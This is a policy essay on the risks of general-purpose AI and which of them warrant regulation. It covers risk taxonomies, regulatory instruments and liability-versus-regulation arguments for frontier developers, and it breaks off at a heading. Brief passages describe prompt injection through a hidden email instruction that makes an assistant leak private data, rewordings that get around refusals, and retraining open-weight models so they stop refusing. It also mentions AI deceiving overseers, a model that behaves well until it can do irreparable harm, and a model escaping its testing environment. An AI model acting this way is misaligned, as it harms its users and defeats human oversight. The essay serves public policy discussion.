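# The dangers of general-purpose AI and which of them warrant regulation

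## What general-purpose AI is and what harms are attributed to it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of tasks in many settings, from writing essays and debugging programs to translating contracts and drawing pictures. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Critics blame the technology for several kinds of harm. Some are ordinary crimes, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Others show up only in statistics, such as discrimination or a fall in hiring. Still others have not happened, such as AI systems that nobody can control. Legislators disagree about which of these harms deserve a law, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they have different harms in mind when they talk about "the risks of AI".

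The *International AI Safety Report* provides the closest thing to a common vocabulary. Governments commissioned this survey of the science at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Most of the definitions below come from the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

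### Models, systems and agents

Older AI programs mostly did one job, such as playing chess. To build a general-purpose AI, developers take a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Because the examples cover a huge range of subjects, the same model can write poetry, answer tax questions and produce computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds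 of millions of dollars.

Whether a borderline system counts as general-purpose is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules but cannot hold a conversation, because scientists can adapt it to various tasks.

A model is the trained network alone, while a system is the product that people use, which combines one or more models with components such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. A good deal of law depends on this distinction. One model can be used in thousands of products from other companies. If a shop's customer-service bot misleads a buyer, the fault may lie in the model, in the filters, or in the instructions that the shop gave it. A rule about models binds the company that trained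 the network, while a rule about systems or their uses binds whoever offered the product to the public.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. Developers give the model tools, such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer, and wrap it in software that lets it plan a step, act, check the result and plan again. Agents already write software, run web searches and buy things online. A reader has some chance of catching a chatbot's false sentence, but an agent's mistakes are actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and a person may learn of them only afterwards.

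### Open weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so developers have to choose how much access to give. A company can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it to the public through an app, as the image generator Midjourney does, or let outside programmers send requests to it from their own software. Some companies also let customers train a hosted model further. An open-weight release gives more access than any of these, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Meta did this with Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since the training data and training code tend to stay private.

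Open weights do a lot of good. They let a small laboratory adapt a model to a minority language without spending hundreds of millions of dollars, let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and let independent researchers look for flaws. But nobody can take a release back. The owner of a hosted model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Users can also retrain their own copy, unmonitored by any company, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. At the end of 2025 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a safeguard that exists only on a company's servers can delay the misuse of a new capability by only about a year.

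### Misuse, malfunction and societal risk

The harms are usually grouped by how they come about. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used three groups, and later editions kept them.

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system. Criminals have used AI to copy the voices of executives and relatives, and some company executives have authorised transfers of millions to the impostors. Misuse also includes fake sexual images, propaganda, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

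Malfunction is harm that arises because the system errs or acts against the intention of its developer or user. For example, a programmer might ask for a login page, and the system might write one with a security hole that the company then puts online. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain, is also a malfunction, but on a much larger scale.

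Societal risk comes from the wide use of AI, without any single attacker or failure. The standard example is AI's effect on jobs. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Every employer involved may have acted lawfully, and every system may have worked as designed. Bengio and colleagues call this group "systemic risks", which is confusing because the EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for a legal category that covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

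Dividing harms into misuse, malfunctions and societal harms is useful because it helps identify who could have prevented them. In cases of misuse, this is the person who misused the system, and also the developer, who might have built better safeguards. A malfunction resembles a defect in the developer's product. Societal harms have no obvious culprit, so the question of preventing them falls more to governments.

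The categories of harm overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They place manipulation under misuse, which fits a swindler who uses a chatbot to talk a pensioner out of her savings. But a companion app that its makers have tuned to keep people chatting can foster dependence or reinforce a harmful belief without anyone having planned it, which looks more like malfunction. If manipulative content spreads until people stop trusting what they read, the damage is societal. A system that could deceive its overseers would be a step towards loss of control. Loss of control can also happen slowly, without any component failing, if people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in charge.

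*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,480 risks from published lists by cause. It attributes 42% to an AI system's decision or action and 38% to a human's. For about a fifth, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between the two. A law that depends on assigning each harm to a single cause will therefore be hard to apply in borderline cases, and a single incident may call for one duty on the developer and another on the user.

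### How the lists of harms differ

Any list of AI's dangers leaves some out, and the selection changed between the two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, lists the thirteen risks covered in the first edition (2025). Four were kinds of malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks. Three were malfunctions: unreliability, bias and loss of control. The other six were disruption of the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration with its single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement.

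The 2026 edition has chapters on eight harms. It drops the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the research divide and market concentration, and adds one on human autonomy, which covers the worry that relying on AI weakens people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this area because the science is least developed there and policymakers most acutely face an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until harm may have been done. They left the broader social questions to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves out some of the best-documented harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025),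 which adopts the same three groups, took from the earlier international work a short list of harms with clear and established evidence: scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliability and privacy violations. Bias and privacy no longer have a chapter in the 2026 report, but this reflects its narrower scope rather than reduced concern about them.

Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk in their report does not necessarily mean that it is likely, is severe or "requires policy action". They make no policy recommendations, so campaigners who cite the report as proof that some danger needs a law are drawing their own conclusion.

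Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) classify the harms differently in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference. They sort them mostly by where the damage falls, under five headings: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risk. Catastrophe has its own heading, whereas Bengio and colleagues group loss of control with ordinary unreliability. Qiao and colleagues call military uses important but leave them outside the study's scope.

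The broadest catalogue is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Slattery and colleagues describe. They searched for published frameworks that classify AI risks, found 74 that qualified, and copied out every category and subcategory. The resulting database has 1,725 entries under seven domains and 24 subdomains. It includes everything that the 2026 safety report dropped, from unfair discrimination to the energy consumption of data centres, and subjects that few other lists cover, such as the welfare of AI systems.

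The figure of 1,725 counts risks that other people have written down, so the same risk can appear many times in different words. Slattery and colleagues could place only 1,506 of the entries in a domain. The rest lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk; one framework, for instance, had listed "governance - regulation". According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories from 43 frameworks. The count has since more than doubled because the team added more frameworks, so the increase does not show that AI has become more dangerous.

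None of the source frameworks covered all 24 subdomains. The average one covered 8, and the most complete covered 20. More than three quarters discussed the safety and failures of AI systems, while only 7% mentioned risks from many agents interacting, which matter more as companies put agents to work in teams. The Repository is useful for finding risks that a proposed law omits, but it cannot show which risks the law should address first, because Slattery and colleagues did not rate how likely or severe they are.

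### From company policy to ban

Governments and companies have produced a great many responses already. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project to sort more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks that they cover. The instruments are far fewer than the documents. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

| Instrument | What it asks | What follows a breach |
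|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A developer sets rules for itself | Little; the company can rewrite the rules |
| Public pledge | Developers promise in public to take certain steps | Embarrassment |
| Technical standard | An expert body sets out how to build or test a system, and firms usually choose whether to follow it | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
| Disclosure duty | The law makes a developer publish or report facts, such as test results or serious incidents | A penalty for silence or falsehood |
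| Liability | Whoever is responsible for a harm pays for it afterwards | Damages in court |
| Mandatory testing or audit | A developer must test its model, or let outsiders check it | A fine, or an order to withdraw the product |
| Licence | Nobody may train or release certain models without a regulator's permission | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Ban | The state forbids a use, a product or a kind of development | Prosecution or closure |

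The order is approximate, because heavy liability can deter a company more than a weak audit, and real schemes combine measures from different levels. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which state the severe risks they test for and what they will do at set levels of danger. These frameworks began as company policy, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of them into legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice is non-binding, but developers that sign it commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

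Qiao and colleagues suggest matching the response to how a harm unfolds. They advise quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and steady monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over years, such as those on employment. For damage that may be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Few people would dispute this in principle, but they disagree about which harms fit which description and whether the law should bind the developer, the user or both.

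There are four main positions on how to regulate general-purpose AI. The first is that the law should apply only to the few developers of frontier models and cover only catastrophic risks, because mass casualties or vast damage are the hardest harms for a society to repair. The second is that the law should also protect people from discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and other harms to rights and society, many of which are already happening. The third is that the law should regulate uses of AI, in hiring or medicine for example, rather than the models, because the same model can be used for good or bad ends. The fourth and most restrictive is that governments should stop or cap the most dangerous development, because testing and disclosure cannot make it safe.

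## The tests for deciding whether a risk needs a law

A government normally needs a stronger reason to restrict a product than that it could hurt someone. Kitchen knives and ladders can hurt people, and shops are still allowed to sell them. Over the past century, economists, lawyers and regulators have developed tests for when a restriction is justified, mostly for factories, drugs and cars, and all sides in the AI debate use them. Applying them means asking whether the harm falls on outsiders, whether buyers can see the danger, how bad and how lasting the damage would be, what the technology adds to existing dangers, whether an existing law already covers it, and whether officials could enforce a new one at a tolerable cost. These are sensible questions, but each can mislead a legislator.

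### Harm to outsiders and hidden dangers

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. In the textbook case, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Because the owner does not pay to have it cleaned, the factory makes more smoke than it otherwise would. Similarly, an AI developer might collect a subscription fee from a criminal who uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear the loss, so the developer has less reason to spend money on safeguards than if it had to pay for the damage.

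Taken alone, this argument would justify regulating almost everything people do, since almost all of it affects somebody else. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan emphasizes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that benefits spill over too. A model that speeds up drug research helps patients who will never pay its developer. A law that charges the developer for every harm to outsiders, without crediting it for the benefits, may result in too few such models.

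*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that regulators should also have to prove harm. A regulator who believes that AI misinformation damaged an election, for example, should show that it did with more than a few hand-picked cases. This standard is fair for harms that would have left evidence by now, such as fraud, but it works badly for a harm that has never happened. The Institute accepts that existential risks may need more aggressive treatment than other risks.

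Some sales harm only the buyer, who cannot see the danger in the product. According to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), customers who knew exactly how risky each product was would pay less for the risky ones, and manufacturers would make them safer without any law. Customers who lack this information cannot exert that pressure. For example, a small firm that buys an AI coding assistant has no practical way to tell how often the assistant writes insecure code, which is a reason to make the developer publish test results.

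A regulator may not know better than the buyer. Ramakrishnan points out that most of the expertise on frontier models is within the companies that build them. Former employees of those companies founded many of the outside organisations that test models, and these organisations still need the companies' permission to access the models.

### Severity and irreversibility

Older industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

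Risk limits combine how bad a harm is with how likely it is. This guards against the common mistake of treating a risk as urgent because the outcome would be terrible, without considering the odds. Aviation engineers can estimate those odds from decades of failure records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. For now, they want developers to use risk limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards.

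Irreversible harm deserves extra weight because it leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. A city that regrets using a biased welfare algorithm can switch it off and at least partly compensate the people it wronged, but nobody can recall a contagious virus once it is spreading. Delay also does irreversible harm. If a rule holds up a useful drug for five years, patients who needed it die in the meantime.

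### Marginal risk

Chemistry textbooks and search engines also help poisoners, and few people want to ban them. So it matters how much danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, which is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, borrowing from the way computer-security experts analyse threats. They wrote it for models with open weights. It has six steps:

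1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some researchers had described what a model could do, but not what criminals could already do without it. This does not make the studies wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

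Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. The added risk from automated searches for security holes in software looked low, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. The added risk from fake sexual images was considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images. But open image models let users without any skill make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, there were real victims, and good defences were hard to find.

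The finding of low marginal risk for software dates from early 2024. By April 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, Anthropic was reporting that one of its new models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so this does not refute their method. But a finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models examined, so researchers have to keep measuring uplift as new ones appear.

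The choice of comparison can also mislead. If a regulator compares each new model with the best one already on the market, every step may look small, but after ten approvals the total increase in risk may be one that nobody would have accepted at the outset. For loss of control there is hardly anything to compare with, since no earlier technology could plan its own escape from its operators, and Kapoor and colleagues leave such scenarios aside as speculative. They also say that their procedure does not weigh a model's benefits and cannot identify dangers that nobody has thought of. The procedure is good at exposing exaggerated fears, but a government cannot rely on it to decide whether to permit a release.

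### Gaps in the law and the cost of enforcement

A new law is unnecessary where existing law works. Fraud is a crime whether or not the swindler cloned a voice. Tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, also applies to new technology without new legislation. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who killed himself, has sued OpenAI under tort law, alleging that a chatbot encouraged him.

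A statute's wording may cover a harm even when victims have no practical way to enforce it. A job applicant may have a legal right not to be discriminated against but no way to find out that a program rejected her for her age. Existing law also has gaps that are easy to miss. Ramakrishnan observes, for example, that product liability would not cover damage a model did after escaping from its developer's own testing environment.

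Governments must also be able to enforce a rule at a reasonable cost, which tempts them to regulate whatever is easiest to measure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives an example from nuclear power. The US government promised to cover part of the operators' liability for accidents and charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output. The fee was easy to check, but it gave operators no reason to run a plant carefully once it was built. Thresholds based on the computation used to train a model are also easy to check, but they likewise give developers no reason to handle a model carefully once it is trained.

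### Paying afterwards or preventing beforehand

Even when a risk clearly calls for law, a legislature has to choose between liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay afterwards, and regulation, which sets rules beforehand for what people must do. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the standard comparison of the two.

The case for liability rests on a simple model in which firms choose the best level of care without officials having to inspect them. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so its own expected cost is also *x + p(x)h*, and the level of care that minimizes its cost also minimizes society's. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care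 than the court thinks it should have. If the court sets that standard correctly, the firm will meet it, since this is cheaper than paying for the harm.

Reality departs from the model in several ways, and Shavell's four factors describe the ones that matter most for the choice:

- **Knowledge.** A firm that understands its own risks better than officials do can find the cheapest precautions, which favours liability. Where officials know more, rules do better.
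- **Ability to pay.** A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing at that point.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, or may have lost too little to make a case worthwhile.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability costs money only when somebody gets hurt, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. Lawsuits are expensive, though. By the estimates that Shavell cites, the system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

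For a pandemic that an attacker starts with the help of an AI model, the tests strongly favour preventive regulation over liability. The relevant knowledge is split between the developer, which knows its model, and government scientists and intelligence agencies, which know more about pathogens and the people who want them. No company could pay for the damage. Lawsuits would be difficult even if the courts were working normally, since the victims would have to show that the model made a difference, and an attacker who ran an open-weight copy at home would leave no record with the developer. Liability costs less to administer, but regulation need not be very expensive because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise.

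The tests give a different result for a biased hiring tool. The vendor and the employer have the data on who gets rejected, and an official would struggle to say which questions a warehouse ought to ask its applicants. The company can usually pay damages, because a wrongly rejected applicant has lost some months of wages, which a company of any size can afford. But the applicant may never sue, because they probably never learn what happened. For harms that often escape suit, Shavell proposes raising the damages, so that if only one wrong in ten leads to a judgment, the court awards ten times the harm. Another remedy is to make employers publish their rejection rates by group, so that victims can find out that they have a case. Sending inspectors to examine every tool at thousands of employers would cost far more.

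Shavell concluded that existing law roughly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating large hazards to health and the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) adds that using both is generally better than relying on one. Regulators lack information and courts miss cases, so each can make up for some of the other's failures.

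Businesses sometimes have reason to prefer rules, because courts make mistakes and a firm that cannot predict their verdicts may stay out of a useful line of work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that safety standards can encourage activity by making the legal risk predictable, and that in some situations compliance should protect a firm from being sued at all. This protection is attractive if the standards are good, but under poor standards it removes a firm's remaining reason to do better.

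### When the firm cannot pay

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's limited ability to pay weakens liability. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to remove the danger. But if the developer can lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. Even if every victim sues and every court decides correctly, liability gives the developer reason to spend only a twentieth of what prevention is worth to society.

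Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such parties may take too little care and may also engage in dangerous activities they should avoid altogether. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it would bear so little of the loss.

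The negligence rule helps somewhat. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release may persuade a jury that the developer took proper care, and it would then avoid bankruptcy.

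How much this helps depends on what the precaution costs. In the invented example, suppose a safety measure would halve the yearly chance of catastrophe, which is worth $500 million a year to society. Adopting it would save the developer $25 million a year under strict liability. Under negligence, it would save up to $50 million if it protected the developer from liability altogether. That is a tenth of its value to society. Company managers have other motives, including their jobs and reputations, but a precaution that cost more than $50 million a year would still lose the firm money under either rule.

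Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, but Shavell found that it works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise it may make the firm less careful. A utility that could lose $200 million of its own might train its operators properly, but if it has a $1 billion policy and the insurer cannot judge the training, it may not bother. Insurers would struggle to judge whether a frontier model is safe, and a policy for $1 trillion is hard to imagine. Shavell also considered requiring minimum assets, which would keep out firms that could easily cover the *expected* harm, and criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money to lose but are costly to impose. Safety regulation does not depend on a firm's assets, but the regulator must know what to require.

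### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that liability can do more. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. In an essay for Noema magazine, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or two million.

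Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that such near misses happen once in ten years on average and do $10 million of damage each. Ordinary compensation for them would raise the developer's expected loss by only $1 million a year, to $51 million. To raise it to the full social cost, the court would have to add about $9.5 billion to each award. The developer could pay this, and would have good reason to prevent both the small accident and the large one.

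The punishment in this calculation is 950 times the compensation, which also creates a legal problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punishment to compensation would be constitutional. Trout warns that the scheme may violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change in tort law. Trout also raises the practical objections that the right near misses may be hard to find, that judges' and juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that a company facing such erratic penalties might decide good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

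Weil has conceded two further limits. The first is that a company might learn to eliminate the small accidents that bring lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that courts should base the award on how far measures against the small harm would also reduce the large one. This formula is sensible, but a jury would have trouble applying it. The second limit is that the scheme deters only disasters that have smaller, more frequent accidents related to them. In the example, near misses would have to be about 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. If they were any rarer, the necessary award would exceed the $50 billion that the developer can lose. A model that behaved well until it could do irreparable damage would produce no near misses.

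Trout would replace the uncertain penalty with a fee. Developers would pay the government for each training run that used more than a set amount of computation. The fee would depend on the run's estimated risk, and the money would fund safety research. The estimates would come from a survey that paid experts in a way designed to reward honest answers, and the organisers could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. A fee gives companies a clearer signal than an occasional enormous verdict, but it depends on experts' guesses about events that have never occurred. Trout also says that governments are themselves judgment proof against human extinction.

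Ramakrishnan's objection applies to every kind of liability. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that a future plaintiff can use, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to look. This matters more for AI than for most products, because society relies on the developers to discover the risks. A firm that expects a ruinous judgment may also gamble on a still riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

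The two professors also disagree about negligence. Weil argues that a court can find a developer negligent only for omitting a particular precaution, so victims get nothing when a model does harm that current science could neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find that releasing such a model was itself negligent. They have also come to disagree about the role of liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives, and according to a Harvard College notice of a February 2026 talk, Weil still calls it the central pillar. Ramakrishnan published a newspaper article in 2024 under the headline that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but two years later, with dangerous capabilities emerging, considers advance regulation urgent. Ramakrishnan's argument is more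 convincing for catastrophic risk, because liability is weakest where the harm is largest and gives no early warning. Weil's case for making developers pay is much stronger for smaller harms.

### Costs and benefits, precaution, and rights

The discussion so far treats harm as a quantity that a government can weigh against other quantities. Cost-benefit analysis does this explicitly, adding up the gains and losses from each possible rule and choosing the one with the best balance. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge Richard Posner defended the method even for disasters that might end civilisation. When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, he proposed calculating the probability implied by what the government already spends to prevent it. If $10 million a year would remove the danger of the trillion-dollar harm in the example, a government that spends that amount is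 acting as if the yearly chance of the harm were 1 in 100,000. Anyone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 would conclude that the spending is far too low.

Supporters of precaution reply that some dangers warrant action before anyone can do such sums. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, since stopping a technology has dangers of its own. A ban on powerful AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine. Sunstein kept a narrower version of the principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, where it may be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome. Much of the argument about frontier models is over whether they fit that description. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), Fry argues that some AI technologies do, because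 neither the likelihood nor the size of the harm can be calculated. If so, the "1 in 1,000" in the example has no basis, and the choice depends on how much a society would give up to avoid an outcome it cannot rule out.

Both approaches allow a large enough benefit to justify a harm, but a rights-based view rules this out for at least some harms. Suppose a hiring program picks more productive workers on average but turns away nearly everyone with a disability. The employer might gain more money than the applicants lose, but on this view that is irrelevant, because the applicants have a right to fair treatment that other people's profits do not override. Severity also matters less on this view, since a wrong to one person can be enough to justify a law, even without casualties or billions in damage.

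The EU's AI Act partly follows this reasoning. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, but the prohibitions have exceptions. Emotion recognition is legal at work for medical or safety reasons, and the police may use live facial recognition in public to search for missing persons or prevent a terrorist attack. Because rights conflict with one another, legislators who refuse to trade them against money still have to weigh them against other people's safety. The rights-based test is most useful for identifying harms that a government may not justify by economic growth alone. It gives less guidance on a pandemic, where nobody disputes that the harm would be wrong and the question is how much to spend on preventing it.

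More broadly, Fry objects that the word "risk" makes political choices look like measurements. Before anyone can measure a risk, someone has to decide whose losses count and how much loss is acceptable, and Fry argues that these decisions tend to favour dominant groups and leave out marginalised ones. For instance, a statute that defines harm only as death or financial loss won't cover a welfare office's software that humiliates thousands of people.

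The criticism is right about where politics enters, but a law written in terms of rights also requires political choices about who holds which right. Numerical limits can also take fairness into account. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons because the people there are especially vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues favour numerical limits but agree that the ethical view behind a limit is rarely explicit. They regard regulators, rather than AI companies, as the most legitimate people to set one.

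## The case for regulating catastrophic risk at the developers

The narrowest of the four positions would put legal duties only on the few companies that build frontier models, and only for risks of mass death or enormous damage. Supporters include AI safety campaigners, legislators from both American parties and some of the companies themselves. Most accept that AI does other kinds of harm. They argue that other laws are least able to deal with mass-casualty risks, and that the developer is often the only party who can act in time.

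*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and detailed version of the argument. Its 24 contributors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so the argument is worth checking on its merits. It rests on three features of frontier models.

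### Surprise, misuse and spread

The first feature is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly, as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian did in earlier language models. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without them, capabilities could appear unexpectedly, because nobody can test a model on every possible task and because models gain abilities after release. Users discovered, for example, that language models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step. Connecting a model to a search engine or retraining it on specialist data can also give it new abilities. A model that passed its safety tests may therefore later be able to do something that nobody thought to test.

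Second, preventing a released model from doing harm is hard. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email that looks harmless to its recipient but tells her AI assistant to send her private data to a stranger. Sometimes the request itself gives no reason to refuse, because the same persuasive paragraph can be advertising or propaganda depending on who publishes it. Stricter filters prevent some of this harm, but they also block requests from honest users.

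Third, capabilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build, but using a finished one was vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples of how fast capabilities can spread. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Academics took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of the protein model mentioned earlier. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

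When Anderljung and colleagues wrote, they did not think any model on the market was dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, but they wanted rules in place before one was. Events since then have strengthened their case. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its vulnerability-finding model, Mythos. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the restriction led even a White House committed to deregulation to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The White House settled for a voluntary scheme.

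### Why the developer, and why only mass harm

If a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a law about the use of AI in hospitals or power stations would not affect a terrorist who consults it at home. Regulators can inspect a hospital and revoke its licence, but they have little power over criminals and hostile governments. By contrast, the developer can discover the capability in testing, withhold the weights, guard them against theft and watch for suspicious use. Once the weights are public, it can do almost none of this. The developer's legal duties therefore have to apply before release, and the duty to prevent theft has to apply while the model is still in development.

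This reasoning is persuasive for general-purpose models from companies within the law's reach. Regulation would do little about a foreign developer that ignores the rules, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Their proposal also excludes narrow models, which can be dangerous too. One research group asked a drug-discovery program for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would deal with such tools separately, because someone who builds a narrow model for a dangerous purpose usually knows what it is for, and existing law should already cover that person. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a frontier law alone would leave the tools themselves unregulated.

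There are several reasons to limit the duties to mass harm. Liability works worst there, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The duties are also expensive, and hiring outside experts to probe a model or protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service is easier to justify when thousands of lives may depend on it. Developers are also better placed to test for some harms than for others. A developer can test whether its model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but it cannot easily tell whether a warehouse in Ohio will use the model to reject older applicants.

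The last reason is that a narrower bill is more likely to pass, because adding copyright, discrimination and job losses to a bill about bioweapons gives more people a reason to oppose it. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, closer to what the companies already did, became law.

None of this shows that other harms should go unregulated. Anderljung and colleagues say that frontier rules should be only one part of a broader policy, and they also want urgent action on the risks of existing systems. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, which the American frontier laws do not cover.

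### From SB 1047 to the state laws

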